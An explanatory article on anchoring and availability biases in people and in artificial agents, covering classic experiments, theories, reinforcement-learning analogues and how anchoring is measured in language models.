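# Anchoring and availability in artificial agents

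## What are anchoring and availability, and what would it mean for a machine to have them?

Anchoring and availability are two habits of human judgement that psychologists have studied since the early 1970s. Anchoring is the tendency to estimate a quantity closer to a number one has just considered. People who have just considered whether a river is longer than 4,000 kilometres tend to give higher estimates of its length than people who were asked about 1,000 kilometres. Availability is the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. For example, a driver who has just passed an overturned car rates accidents as more likely for a while afterwards. Both habits are relevant to artificial agents because programs now produce the same kinds of estimates, and the most widely used of these programs learned from text that people wrote.

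### The wheel of fortune and the letter K

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) reported what became the standard demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune land on a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in groups whose wheel gave 10 and 45 per cent in groups whose wheel gave 65. Paying participants for accurate answers did not reduce the difference.

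The wheel's number is an *anchor*, a number or other starting value that someone encounters before making a judgement. An *anchoring effect* is a shift of an estimate towards an anchor, compared with the estimate people give without it or with a different one. Here, anchors 55 points apart produced answers 20 points apart. The ratio of the second gap to the first, called the anchoring index, is about 0.36.

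People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which is larger when the sequence starts at 8.

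The classic example of availability is the question of whether a word picked at random from an English text is more likely to start with K or to have K as its third letter. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people this question about the letters K, L, N, R and V. For most of the letters, 105 people judged the first position more likely, and the median guess for each letter was a ratio of two to one in favour of the first position. All five letters are in fact more common in third place, K by a factor of two. The proposed explanation is that people can search their memory by first letter much more easily than by third, so they think of *kettle* sooner than *bike*. Fame has a similar effect. People who heard a list of names in which the women were more famous than the men wrongly judged that the list had more women, and when the men were more famous, they wrongly judged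 that it had more men.

The shortcut relies on people's ability to judge how easily things will come to mind, and they do this well. In another of the 1973 experiments, half the participants took seven seconds to guess how many words they could build in two minutes from a grid of nine letters, and the other half built them. Over sixteen grids, the average guesses and the average counts correlated at 0.96. People go wrong when how easily something comes to mind doesn't match how often it occurs.

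A heuristic is a shortcut that often works, and a bias is a systematic error that the shortcut can cause. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of eyesight. Distant objects look less sharp, so blur is a decent clue to distance, but in poor visibility it makes people overestimate distances. The letter study has the same structure, though retellings often leave this out. In the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and the five in the experiment came from those eight. For most consonants the shortcut gives the right answer. So although the experiment is good evidence about how people make such judgements, it does little to show that they are usually wrong about letters. Likewise, a test that consists entirely of trick cases is poor evidence that a machine is usually wrong.

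### How well human anchoring holds up

Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. A large replication project asked 36 samples of people classic anchoring questions about matters of fact and found stronger effects than the original study, according to *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. Several other effects tested in the same project failed to replicate.

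The broadest summary is Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis that pools 2,601 effect sizes from earlier studies. It found an average Hedges' g of 0.825 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The average stayed large after adjustment for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones.

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. A value of 0.825 means that the averages are about four-fifths of a standard deviation apart. If the answers follow bell curves, a person picked at random from the high-anchor group will give a larger estimate than a person picked at random from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if the anchors had no effect. Hedges'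 g does not measure how far the answers moved as a share of the distance between the anchors.

This average also combines very different cases. About 94 per cent of the variation among the pooled effect sizes is beyond what sampling error would produce. Schley and Weingarten found reduced or null effects for random numbers, for numbers that people happened to come across before judging, and for anchors on a different dimension from the question, such as a height given before an estimate of a width.

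This is a problem for the textbook account, because the wheel of fortune produces random numbers. An *irrelevant anchor*, such as the output of a slot machine, carries no information about the answer, while an *informative anchor*, such as a figure from a reference source, is presented to the judge as evidence about it. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued a house after reading a file that included its listing price. Agents who saw a higher listing price gave higher valuations. But a listing price is some evidence of what a house is worth, so it is sensible to move somewhat towards it. Informative anchors may account for a good part of the average effect in the human literature.

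Random anchors can still affect estimates. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), participants compared thirteen random numbers with thirteen different objects, and the numbers influenced their later estimates of those objects. Irrelevant numbers may have this effect because participants explicitly compare them with the object, as the wheel experiment also required.

Pooled studies differ in many ways at once, so a link between one feature of a study and weaker anchoring could have another cause. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addressed this problem with a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people. Anchors that gave less information about the answer produced smaller effects, as did attempts at debiasing. More extreme anchors and a mental load on the participants produced larger ones. Incentives made little or no difference, as in 1974, although the meta-analysis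 had linked them to weaker anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues wrote that explicit instructions to correct for anchoring do not reduce it, but both the meta-analysis and the metastudy suggest that such warnings do.

### Why people anchor

Mussweiler and colleagues point out that the word "anchoring" describes the direction in which estimates move. It does not explain why they move, and psychologists still disagree about the cause.

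The oldest explanation for anchoring is insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, argued that people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, where water freezes, and adjust down because alcohol freezes at a lower temperature, but stop at the highest temperature that seems plausible.

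If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote this down as a formula, which in compact form is

$$\text{adjustment}(t) = s \cdot \min\left(\lfloor t/p \rfloor,\ n\right)$$

Here *t* is the time since the anchor, *p* the pause between one jump and the next, *s* the length of a jump and *n* the number of jumps a person makes before stopping. Reducing *t* should lead to fewer jumps and a bigger anchoring effect. But four preregistered studies with 898 people in total did not find stronger anchoring under time pressure. The pooled correlation between time pressure and anchoring strength was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

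Two of those studies are weak tests, because anchoring disappeared when participants chose between two options and reversed when they answered on a visual scale. The other two are harder to dismiss. In one of them, a deadline cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, but anchoring on three classic questions was no stronger. Röseler and colleagues kept the idea of adjustment but dropped the assumption that it goes in only one direction. They suggested that people may move away from an anchor and then part of the way back.

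The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, which Mussweiler and colleagues favour. On this account, the question "higher or lower than 65 per cent?" leads people to test whether the answer might be 65 per cent. They recall facts that fit, such as that Africa is a huge continent, and those facts are still fresh when they make their own estimate. In one experiment, people compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks and then had to recognise words on a screen. They recognised words like *Mercedes* faster after the high figure and words like *VW* faster after the low one.

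Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) later failed to replicate one of the theory's central findings in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also fit it less well than they fit adjustment or an account based on noise in people's judgements. But the metastudy's finding on mental load seems inconsistent with the null results on time pressure, since either should cut adjustment short.

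A simpler possibility is that people take the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation, people usually have a reason for mentioning a number, so listeners do well to keep their estimates near it. Mussweiler and colleagues note that this cannot explain why people anchor on a number from a wheel that the experimenter spins in plain view. The explanation does fit the finding that random numbers have weaker effects.

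### What a language model does with a question

Much of the work on anchoring in machines concerns language models. A *language model* is a network trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. These pieces, called *tokens*, can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and computes probabilities for the next one.

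A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. It continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. *Post-training* is the later training on instructions, preferences or rewards that turns a base model into an assistant. A tendency to rely on numbers in the prompt could arise at either stage.

Asked about African countries in the United Nations, a language model assigns some probability to 25, some to 28, some to 45 and so on. These probabilities, taken over all the possible answers to one prompt, are its *output distribution*. Where an answer takes several tokens, its probability is a product. If the model splits 45 into two digits,

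$$P(45 \mid \text{prompt}) = P(4 \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(5 \mid \text{prompt}, 4) \times P(\text{end} \mid \text{prompt}, 45)$$

where the last factor is the probability that the answer ends there and does not run on to 450. An anchor in the prompt is part of the text on which every one of these factors depends, so it can shift the whole distribution. The user normally sees a single answer, and which one depends on a further rule, such as taking the most probable string or drawing one at random. The human case differs here. Each participant in 1974 gave one number, and the medians of 25 and 45 describe the spread across a group of people. A single model has a spread of its own.

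### Pattern, process and origin

A researcher who reports that a language model "has" anchoring bias may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

The most modest claim is that the machine's answers shift with the anchor in the same pattern as people's answers. Testing this takes little more than prompts with high and low anchors and human results for comparison. The wheel question is a poor test because the experiment and its medians appear in psychology textbooks, so they may also be in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

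A stronger claim is that the machine reaches its answers by a process like the one people use, which answers alone cannot establish. A program could start with a fixed guess of 33.6 per cent and mix in any number it receives at a weight of 0.364. To the nearest whole number, it would return the human medians of 25 after receiving 10 and 45 after receiving 65, without adjusting in steps or retrieving any facts about Africa. The human process is also still disputed, so anyone who argues that a model anchors as people do has to specify which account of human anchoring they mean.

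The problem of process is worse for availability. In people, ease of recall is distinct from frequency, and the letter K experiment relies on a case where the two differ. The closest equivalent to ease of recall in a language model is the probability it assigns to a piece of text, and training fits that probability to how often such text occurs. A fair test therefore needs cases where how often something appears in text differs from how often it occurs in the world.

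The remaining claim is that the machine shows the pattern because it learned from people. For language models this is plausible on its face, since people wrote most of the training text and human ratings often guide post-training. It still needs separate evidence, such as a comparison between a base model and the assistant its developers made from it. A human origin and a humanlike process can each occur without the other. The mixing program above gets its weight from human data, through whoever chose the number, but nothing in it works the way any of the psychologists' accounts say a mind does. A search program that runs out of time close to its starting value resembles the adjustment account, though it has learned nothing from people.

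## Can rules, search procedures and reinforcement learners show these effects?

Programs that never learned from human text can show both anchoring and availability effects, and because these programs are simple, researchers can see exactly where the effects come from. Sometimes a person built the effect in, and sometimes it results from the program having too little time or too few samples. In the second case, the resemblance to human judgement may be more than superficial.

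### Estimates written into rules

Much of the artificial intelligence of the 1970s and 1980s consisted of expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. John Cleary of the University of Calgary gave a typical rule in AAAI's *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986): if there is dark cloud and the air pressure is falling, then it will rain, with certainty 0.6.

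A program made of such rules has no memory to search for examples and no first guess to adjust. If a user mentions an irrelevant number, the output stays the same because no rule uses the number. Testing the program with high and low anchors would therefore give an anchoring index of 0.

But the 0.6 came from a person. Suppose the interviewer asked a forecaster whether the figure was above or below 0.8, and the forecaster, pulled upwards by that number, settled on 0.6. With a starting question about 0.2, the answer might have been 0.4. The program then repeats whichever figure it received for as long as anyone uses it. Because the anchoring happened in the interview, varying the program's inputs will not reveal it. An investigator would have to compare the figure with weather records, or repeat the interview with a different starting question.

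David Cleaves of the US Forest Service raised this problem at the same workshop. His group was building three systems for wildfire control, including one to estimate the risk that a controlled burn escapes and one to estimate how fast crews can clear a strip of ground to stop a fire. He reported that the experts' probabilities of escape were almost always higher than the data showed, and their ranges were too narrow. The experts seemed to be judging by recent or vividly remembered catastrophes, as availability predicts, although Cleaves attributed this to a related shortcut, judging by resemblance to a typical case. When asked why fires escape, the experts quickly named human error and a lack of equipment, but they often left out wind, air temperature and the arrangement of the vegetation unless prompted.

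Cleaves suggested that interviewers counter anchoring by asking for extreme values before the most likely one. He also recommended telling experts how often an event happens in general before they judge a particular case, keeping famous fires from dominating the discussion, and putting off building a prototype, since an early one locks in biased numbers. These proposals came from practice, and Cleaves did not compare systems built with and without them. The paper is decent evidence that experts supply biased numbers, but it does not measure how much worse the resulting systems performed. Cleaves also acknowledged critics who thought psychologists had generalised too far from experiments on unmotivated subjects, and added that the same shortcuts may be part of what makes someone an expert.

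A person can also introduce bias while the program is running. *Psychology of developing and designing expert systems*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the firm Decision Research, advised care when a system asks its users how certain they are. If an earlier figure has anchored a user's answer, the program will use that answer in its calculations without correcting it.

The same paper warned that expert systems may combine rules differently from the way experts reason. If we add to Cleary's example a second rule, that lightning means rain with certainty 0.4, the program becomes more certain of rain when both rules apply than either rule alone would make it. But lightning is largely another sign of the same storm clouds, so the program is counting much of the same evidence twice. This overconfidence comes from the arithmetic, and the forecaster who supplied the two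 numbers may not share it.

### Stopping early

Many other programs start from a guess and improve it step by step, so they do have something to anchor on. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) models human anchoring using one such procedure, Markov chain Monte Carlo.

The model represents what a person knows about a quantity as a probability distribution over its possible values. The estimate begins at the anchor. At each step the procedure proposes a random change, up or down. If the new value is more probable than the current one, the estimate moves there. If it is less probable, the chance of moving is the new value's probability divided by the current value's, so a value half as probable has a 50 per cent chance. After enough steps, the procedure visits each value in proportion to its probability, wherever it started.

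Steps take time, however, and time has a cost. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues define the best number of steps as

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_t \left( \mathbb{E}\,|\hat{x}_t - x| + c\,t \right)$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimate after *t* steps, *x* is the true value and *c* is the cost of one step. Errors shrink by a roughly constant proportion with each step, so later steps remove less error than earlier ones, while every step costs the same. At some point the next step costs more than it saves. For a wide range of realistic costs, that point comes well before the influence of the anchor has disappeared.

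On average, the estimate is approximately a mixture of the anchor *a* and the true value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}_t] \approx r^t a + (1 - r^t)\,x$$

Each step leaves a fraction *r* of the current gap. Subtracting the formula for a low anchor from the formula for a high one, then dividing by the distance between the anchors, gives $r^t$. The anchoring index is therefore the fraction of the original gap that remains after $t$ steps.

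Suppose the best estimate is 40, the anchors are 10 and 65 as on the wheel of fortune, and each step closes 20 per cent of the remaining gap, so *r* is 0.8. After five steps, the share of the original gap that remains is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

| Steps | Estimate from 10 | Estimate from 65 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 65.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 60.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 30.2 | 48.2 | 0.33 |
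| 10 | 36.8 | 42.7 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 0.01 |

Suppose that each step carries a penalty equal to 2 points of error. Starting from 10, the first step removes 6 points of error, the fifth about 2.5 and the sixth slightly less than 2. Starting from 65, the fifth step removes just over 2 points and the sixth about 1.6. Stopping after five steps is therefore best in both cases, although it leaves errors of roughly 10 and 8 points. If the penalty is only half a point, the best stopping points are 12 steps from the low anchor and 11 from the high one, and the index falls to about 0.08.

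The example is slightly unrealistic, because anyone who knew that the answer was 40 could just say so. In the full model, a person sets the number of steps in advance, at a level that works well on average across the problems they usually meet. Extra steps remove the effect of the anchor but add no knowledge, so if someone's beliefs centre on the wrong value, their estimate will end up there.

The model has a mixed record in explaining human anchoring. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues fitted it to an experiment in which participants estimated 15 quantities after low or high anchors. With 29 steps, the model's average anchoring index was 53 per cent, against 48 per cent in the data, and it predicted moderately well which questions would show more anchoring (a correlation of 0.62). In another experiment, some participants had to remember eight letters while estimating. The fitted number of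 steps was 14 for them and 60 for participants with nothing to remember. The model may also explain why paying people for accuracy often fails to reduce anchoring. When someone has little idea of the answer, values on either side of the current estimate look about equally plausible, so extra steps move the estimate back and forth without improving it.

These fits are very flexible, though. The number and size of the steps varied greatly between experiments, and in one, the fit implied that payment raised the number of steps from 5 to 1,000. For that experiment the model predicted that payment would reduce anchoring by 42 per cent, but the actual reduction was 8 per cent. The model also implies that people in a hurry should anchor more, which Röseler and colleagues did not find.

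The case for applying the model to machines is stronger. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues' argument requires only a procedure with diminishing returns, and they do not claim that the brain runs this particular algorithm. They list other such procedures, including gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network during training. Any such program that stops early will give answers that lean towards its starting value. Its designer can check this by running it for longer and watching the index fall. However, some procedures can settle on different answers depending on where they begin, and for those a longer run may not help.

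The program also differs from people in what it anchors on. Its designer usually chooses the starting value, such as zero or a random number, and a figure that happens to appear in the question has no effect unless the program starts from it. People seem to start from such figures without being instructed to. The model explains why they might not move far enough from an anchor, but it assumes that they start there. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues justify that assumption with the idea that people take the number as a hint, which does not explain why people anchor on a number from a wheel of fortune.

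### Imagining too few outcomes

Availability has a similar explanation, with a limit on samples instead of steps. *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) considers someone who has to decide whether to take an action but has time to imagine only a few of its possible outcomes. Ideally, the person would calculate the action's expected utility, the average value of all its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The obvious shortcut is to imagine outcomes in proportion to how likely they are and average their values.

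This shortcut does badly when a rare outcome is disastrous. In their Russian roulette example, a player has a five-in-six chance of a small thrill, worth 1 unit, and a one-in-six chance of death, worth minus a billion. To turn the game down at least 99.99 per cent of the time, the player would need to imagine 51 outcomes. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, as it might be for a motorcycle ride without a helmet, the rider would need to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have a 50 per cent chance of thinking of the disaster at least once.

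Statisticians have a better method, importance sampling. It draws outcomes from a different distribution *q*, which favours the ones that matter most, and then gives each outcome the weight *p*/*q*, where *p* is its true probability. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu use the version of *q* that makes the estimate vary least from one attempt to the next:

$$q(o) \propto p(o) \cdot \left| \Delta u(o) - \mathbb{E}[\Delta u] \right|$$

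Here $\Delta u(o)$ is how much better or worse off the person would be with outcome *o* than without the action. An outcome comes up more often the more likely it is and the further its value is from the average.

For Russian roulette the average value is about minus 167 million. Death is five times as far from this average as survival is, but only a fifth as likely. Probability times distance is therefore the same for both outcomes, and the player should imagine each one half the time. Fourteen imagined games would then include at least one death with a probability of 99.99 per cent.

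Imagining death in half of all games greatly exaggerates its frequency, so the estimate weights each death by 1/3 and each survival by 5/3. Over many samples, these weights bring the share of deaths back to one in six, but over a few samples they correct only part of the distortion. With a single sample, the weight cancels out, and the estimate averages about minus 500 million, which is three times too pessimistic. Imagining death so often means the estimate seldom misses the disaster, but it also biases it when there are few samples.

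One difficulty is that the formula for *q* contains the average that the person is trying to estimate. The version of the model that learns from experience replaces this average with a reference point built up from past outcomes, and each event leaves a memory whose strength depends on its distance from that point. A gambler's one win of $1,000 may then come to mind about as easily as considerably more than a thousand losses of $1 combined. In support of this account, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu found that the more extreme an event was, the more people overestimated its frequency.

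The model covers only part of what psychologists mean by availability. It fits fear of terrorism better than it fits the recall of words containing the letter K. People think of words that start with K, such as *kettle*, sooner than words with K as the third letter, such as *bike*, though *kettle* is no more extreme than *bike*. A program that uses importance sampling can calculate the right weights because it has both the target distribution *p* and the sampling distribution *q*, whereas people cannot see how far their own recall departs from the true frequencies.

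### Replaying surprising experiences

Some reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, use almost the same method on their own past. Many reinforcement learners store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. Each stored item, or transition, records a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. The standard approach draws transitions at random, each with the same probability.

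Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, changed the chances so that the program replays surprising transitions more often. They measured surprise by the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where *V(s)* is the total reward that the program expects from situation *s*, *r* is the reward it then received, *s′* is the next situation and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. If things turn out as the program expected, the error is close to zero. The probability of replaying transition *i* is

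$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \varepsilon$$

The small constant *ε* keeps every transition in play, and *α* sets how strongly surprise counts, with 0 giving equal chances. To compensate, the program multiplies each update by a weight

$$w_i = \left( \frac{1}{N \cdot P(i)} \right)^{\beta}$$

where *N* is the number of stored transitions. When *β* is 1, this is the importance-sampling weight *p*/*q*, with equal chances as the true distribution. Schaul and colleagues started *β* lower and raised it to 1 by the end of training, on the view that a small bias does little harm while the program's estimates are still changing quickly.

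A memory might hold ten transitions, nine with a priority of 1 and a surprising one with a priority of 10. With *α* at 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues chose for this variant, the surprising transition accounts for about 31 per cent of replays instead of 10 per cent. The weights reduce its effective share to about 20 per cent at their initial *β* of 0.4, and to exactly 10 per cent at the end of training.

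A program that learned Atari video games with prioritized replay beat the same program on 41 of 49 games when the latter replayed all stored experiences with equal probability. The reason is clearest in tasks where success is rare, because a few useful transitions would otherwise be lost among thousands of near-identical failures. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the method to training language models, starting from the same formulas. Prioritized replay may also have a biological counterpart. Schaul and colleagues cite studies suggesting that rodents' brains replay experiences more often when they involved reward or a large error.

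The scheme also has weaknesses reminiscent of human memory. When rewards are partly random, a transition can keep looking surprising even though the agent can learn nothing from it. An early version always replayed the transition with the largest error, so one that had a small error at first might not be replayed for a very long time.

Still, the resemblance to availability is limited. A transition loses its priority once the program has learned to predict it, whereas a plane crash can stay vivid for someone who knows how rare crashes are. The program also never judges how common anything is. Over-representation affects what it learns from, and any lasting distortion would appear in its estimates of future reward. The weights are meant to remove that distortion by the end of training, and no comparable correction is known to occur when people recall the news.

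### Learning too much from the first experiences

The closest parallel to anchoring in reinforcement learning is the primacy bias. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) described it as a tendency of programs that learn with neural networks to overfit their first experiences, fitting their details so closely that later learning suffers. They took the name from psychology, where primacy is the tendency to give more weight to the first items in a sequence.

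Ordinary experience replay makes this more likely. Suppose a program adds one transition to its memory at each step and draws one at random from everything stored so far. Over a million steps, it will replay the transition from step 100 about nine times on average, but the one from step 500,000 less than once. Programs that make more updates per new experience rely even more heavily on the early ones.

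Nikishin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to run. The standard program makes one update per step. The experimental version collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them and then returned to normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new data points. They acknowledge that no practical system would train this way, but nine updates per step were enough to make the program perform poorly on the same task.

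One possible explanation for the failure is that a bad runner collects bad data. To test this, a new copy of the program with fresh random weights was given the data from the failing nine-update program. The copy learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the data were good enough and the fault lay in the state of the first program's network.

That result suggested a remedy: reset part or all of the network from time to time but keep the stored experiences. Nikishin and colleagues tried this on 26 Atari games with a program called SPR. The average over the middle half of its scores rose from 0.38 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. On simulated robot tasks scored out of 1,000, the same measure rose from 501 to 656 for one program and from 569 to 762 for another, though the first program's confidence intervals overlapped. Resets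 helped most when the program made many updates per step. They made no real difference on some tasks, such as a simple running task that the program already learned reliably. SPR already used prioritized replay, so replaying surprises had evidently not solved the problem.

Nikishin and colleagues concluded that artificial agents show the primacy bias known from humans, but their experiments support a narrower claim. In an anchoring experiment, estimates move towards the anchor. The robot experiments measured how well the program performed, and a poor score does not show whether its behaviour resembled what it had learned in the first 100 transitions. A closer test would train two programs on different early data and identical later data, then check whether each still favoured the behaviour it had learned from its own early data.

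According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards measurable changes in the network. Some units stop responding to any input, the weights grow very large, or the internal features become so alike that the network can no longer tell situations apart. Such a network has trouble learning anything new, whatever its first experiences were. If this explanation is right, the failing robot resembles a person who has become unable to learn more than one who cannot let go of a first impression.

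The stopping-early model also differs here, because each further step in that model reduces the anchor's influence, and some influence remains only because the search stops to save time. The robot program remained stuck even after almost a million further transitions. Its reliance on a starting point may look the same from outside, but it needs a different remedy. More computation helps a search that stopped too soon, whereas more updates on the same data made the problem worse in these experiments.

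## How is anchoring measured in a language model?

Researchers measure anchoring in a language model by putting a number in the prompt and checking whether the answers move towards it. They supply this anchor themselves because a language model has no anchor setting like a search program's starting value, which the designer can look up and change. Researchers have used different formats and scoring formulas, and the formulas can give conflicting results for the same set of answers. Some indicate anchoring when a model's answers are merely erratic, or even when they move away from the anchor.

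### Two ways to introduce a number

In the comparison format, the model first judges whether the true figure is higher or lower than the anchor and then gives its own estimate. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) use the number of fjords in Norway as an example in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. In the first message, they ask how many there are, add "Is it higher or lower than 2500?" and request a one-word reply. In the second, they ask again how many there are, this time requiring a figure. Standing instructions tell the model to be brief and never to refuse.

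When the model gives its estimate, the text it is continuing already includes its one-word reply. If it wrongly replied "Higher" to a high anchor, its estimate has to be above the anchor to be consistent with that reply, and an estimate that high will count as strong anchoring in the test.

The other format puts an unrelated number before the question and doesn't ask for a comparison. A typical prompt is "The slot machine stopped on 114. What is the weight of a pelican (kg)?" Huang and colleagues compare the answers with those the model gives without the slot machine sentence.

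Participants in the 1974 wheel of fortune experiment saw a random number and then compared it with the answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) includes both steps in a single prompt, which gives the number a roulette wheel landed on, followed by both of the original questions. This is closer to the 1974 procedure than using either step alone, but if the estimate moves, the cause could be the wheel, the comparison or both.

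Pooling results from different formats can therefore hide differences between them. The AnchorBench benchmark, which Borjigin, Hermann, Cyron and Aydin presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026, keeps the formats separate. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), the benchmark separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several prompt pathways, the routes by which an anchor can enter the prompt.

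Some researchers use "anchoring" more loosely. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to mean sensitivity to whatever comes first on a page of search results. The formulas below don't apply to this position effect, because there is no number for an estimate to move towards.

### The anchoring index

For the comparison format, Huang and colleagues use the anchoring index, which they take from a 1995 paper by Jacowitz and Kahneman on human estimates:

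$$\text{AI} = \frac{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{high}}$ and $A_{\text{low}}$ are the two anchors, and $M_{\text{high}}$ and $M_{\text{low}}$ are the median estimates after each. For the wheel of fortune, the index is 20/55, or 0.36. An index below 0 means the estimates moved in the opposite direction to the anchors, and an index above 1 means they moved further than the anchors did. Huang and colleagues give the usual range in human studies as 0.4 to 0.6.

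The anchoring index suits language models better than Hedges' g, which divides the gap between the groups' mean answers by the standard deviation within the groups. A model's answers may hardly vary, so a small gap can produce a large g. Suppose a model answers 30 or 31 equally often after an anchor of 10, and 32 or 33 equally often after an anchor of 65. The gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so g is about 4, far larger than the human average of 0.825. The anchoring index is only 2/55, or about 0.04, because the anchor's effect is tiny, though very consistent.

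The ordinary index works less well for quantities that people and models can misjudge by a factor of ten. Jhang therefore takes logarithms first:

$$\text{AI}_{\log} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

With anchors of 100 and 10,000 and estimates of 300 and 3,000, the ordinary index is 2,700/9,900, or 0.27. On the logarithmic scale, the estimates differ by a factor of 10 and the anchors by a factor of 100, which is twice as far, so the index is 0.5. The two versions usually differ less than this. For the wheel of fortune, the logarithmic index is 0.31. The logarithmic index requires positive numbers and is a poor choice for percentages, because it would count an error from 1 to 2 per cent as much as one from 40 to 80.

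### Building and scoring SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues wanted questions that models could not answer from memory, so they built a set called SynAnchors. It has 60 questions in the comparison format and 40 in the unrelated-number format, both covering ten topics. People wrote a few seed questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated more in the same style. Human annotators then discarded questions that had no checkable answer or that common models could probably answer, looked up the true values on the web, and gave the model feedback for another round of generation.

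SynAnchors includes, for example, a question about how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (about 15 cm), because fewer web pages mention this than mention its height. The question is preceded by a sentence giving the number of notifications on your phone as 514. In the comparison format, the anchors lie between half and twice the true value. For a question about the water used to grow the world's avocados, the true value is 6.9 billion cubic metres and the anchors are 3.65 billion and 10.85 billion. Some questions, such as how much you would pay for a cinema ticket, have no objectively true answer, so the annotators chose a typical figure.

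Huang and colleagues asked a model each comparison question 100 times with the high anchor and 100 times with the low one. In the unrelated-number format, they collected 100 answers with the number and 100 without. They used a small language model to extract the figures from the replies, dropped the largest and smallest 15 per cent of the answers, and excluded any question with too few usable answers.

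A comparison question counts as anchored if the high-anchor and low-anchor answers differ by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.05 in a t-test) and the anchoring index exceeds 0.4. For the avocado question, the medians would have to differ by at least 2.9 billion cubic metres.

The cut-off of 0.4 is strict enough to exclude the wheel of fortune result, which has an index of 0.36. A model with an index of 0.35 on every question would have no anchored questions, although its estimates moved by about a third of the distance between the anchors every time. The share of anchored questions therefore counts only large effects, and the average index is a better guide to whether there is any effect at all.

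By contrast, the significance test is probably too lenient, because dropping the extreme answers makes the model look more consistent than it is. If the answers follow a bell curve and an ordinary t-test is run on the middle 70 per cent, about one in five questions with no anchoring effect would reach p < 0.05, when the figure should be one in twenty. The cut-off for the index removes some of these false alarms, but not those where the medians are far apart by chance.

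A bigger problem is that Huang and colleagues average the absolute value of the index, so a shift away from the anchor counts as anchoring. On a few questions, some models gave lower estimates after the high anchor than after the low one, which made the index negative. Huang and colleagues took absolute values to stop these cases from cancelling out the positive ones. But a model whose median is 45 after an anchor of 10 and 25 after an anchor of 65 has an index of −0.36, which becomes 0.36. If its index on a second question is 0.36, its average is then 0.36 instead of zero. Chance differences between medians also all count as positive, so an average absolute index of 0.1 could mean weak anchoring or none.

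### Relative error

For the unrelated-number format, Huang and colleagues use a different measure, the relative error:

$$\text{R-Error} = \text{Mean}\left( \left| \frac{v_{\text{anchor}} - v_{\text{orig}}}{v_{\text{orig}}} \right| \right)$$

Each pair consists of an answer given with the anchor number in the prompt, $v_{\text{anchor}}$, and an answer given without it, $v_{\text{orig}}$. A question counts as anchored if the difference between paired answers is significant and the relative error exceeds 0.2.

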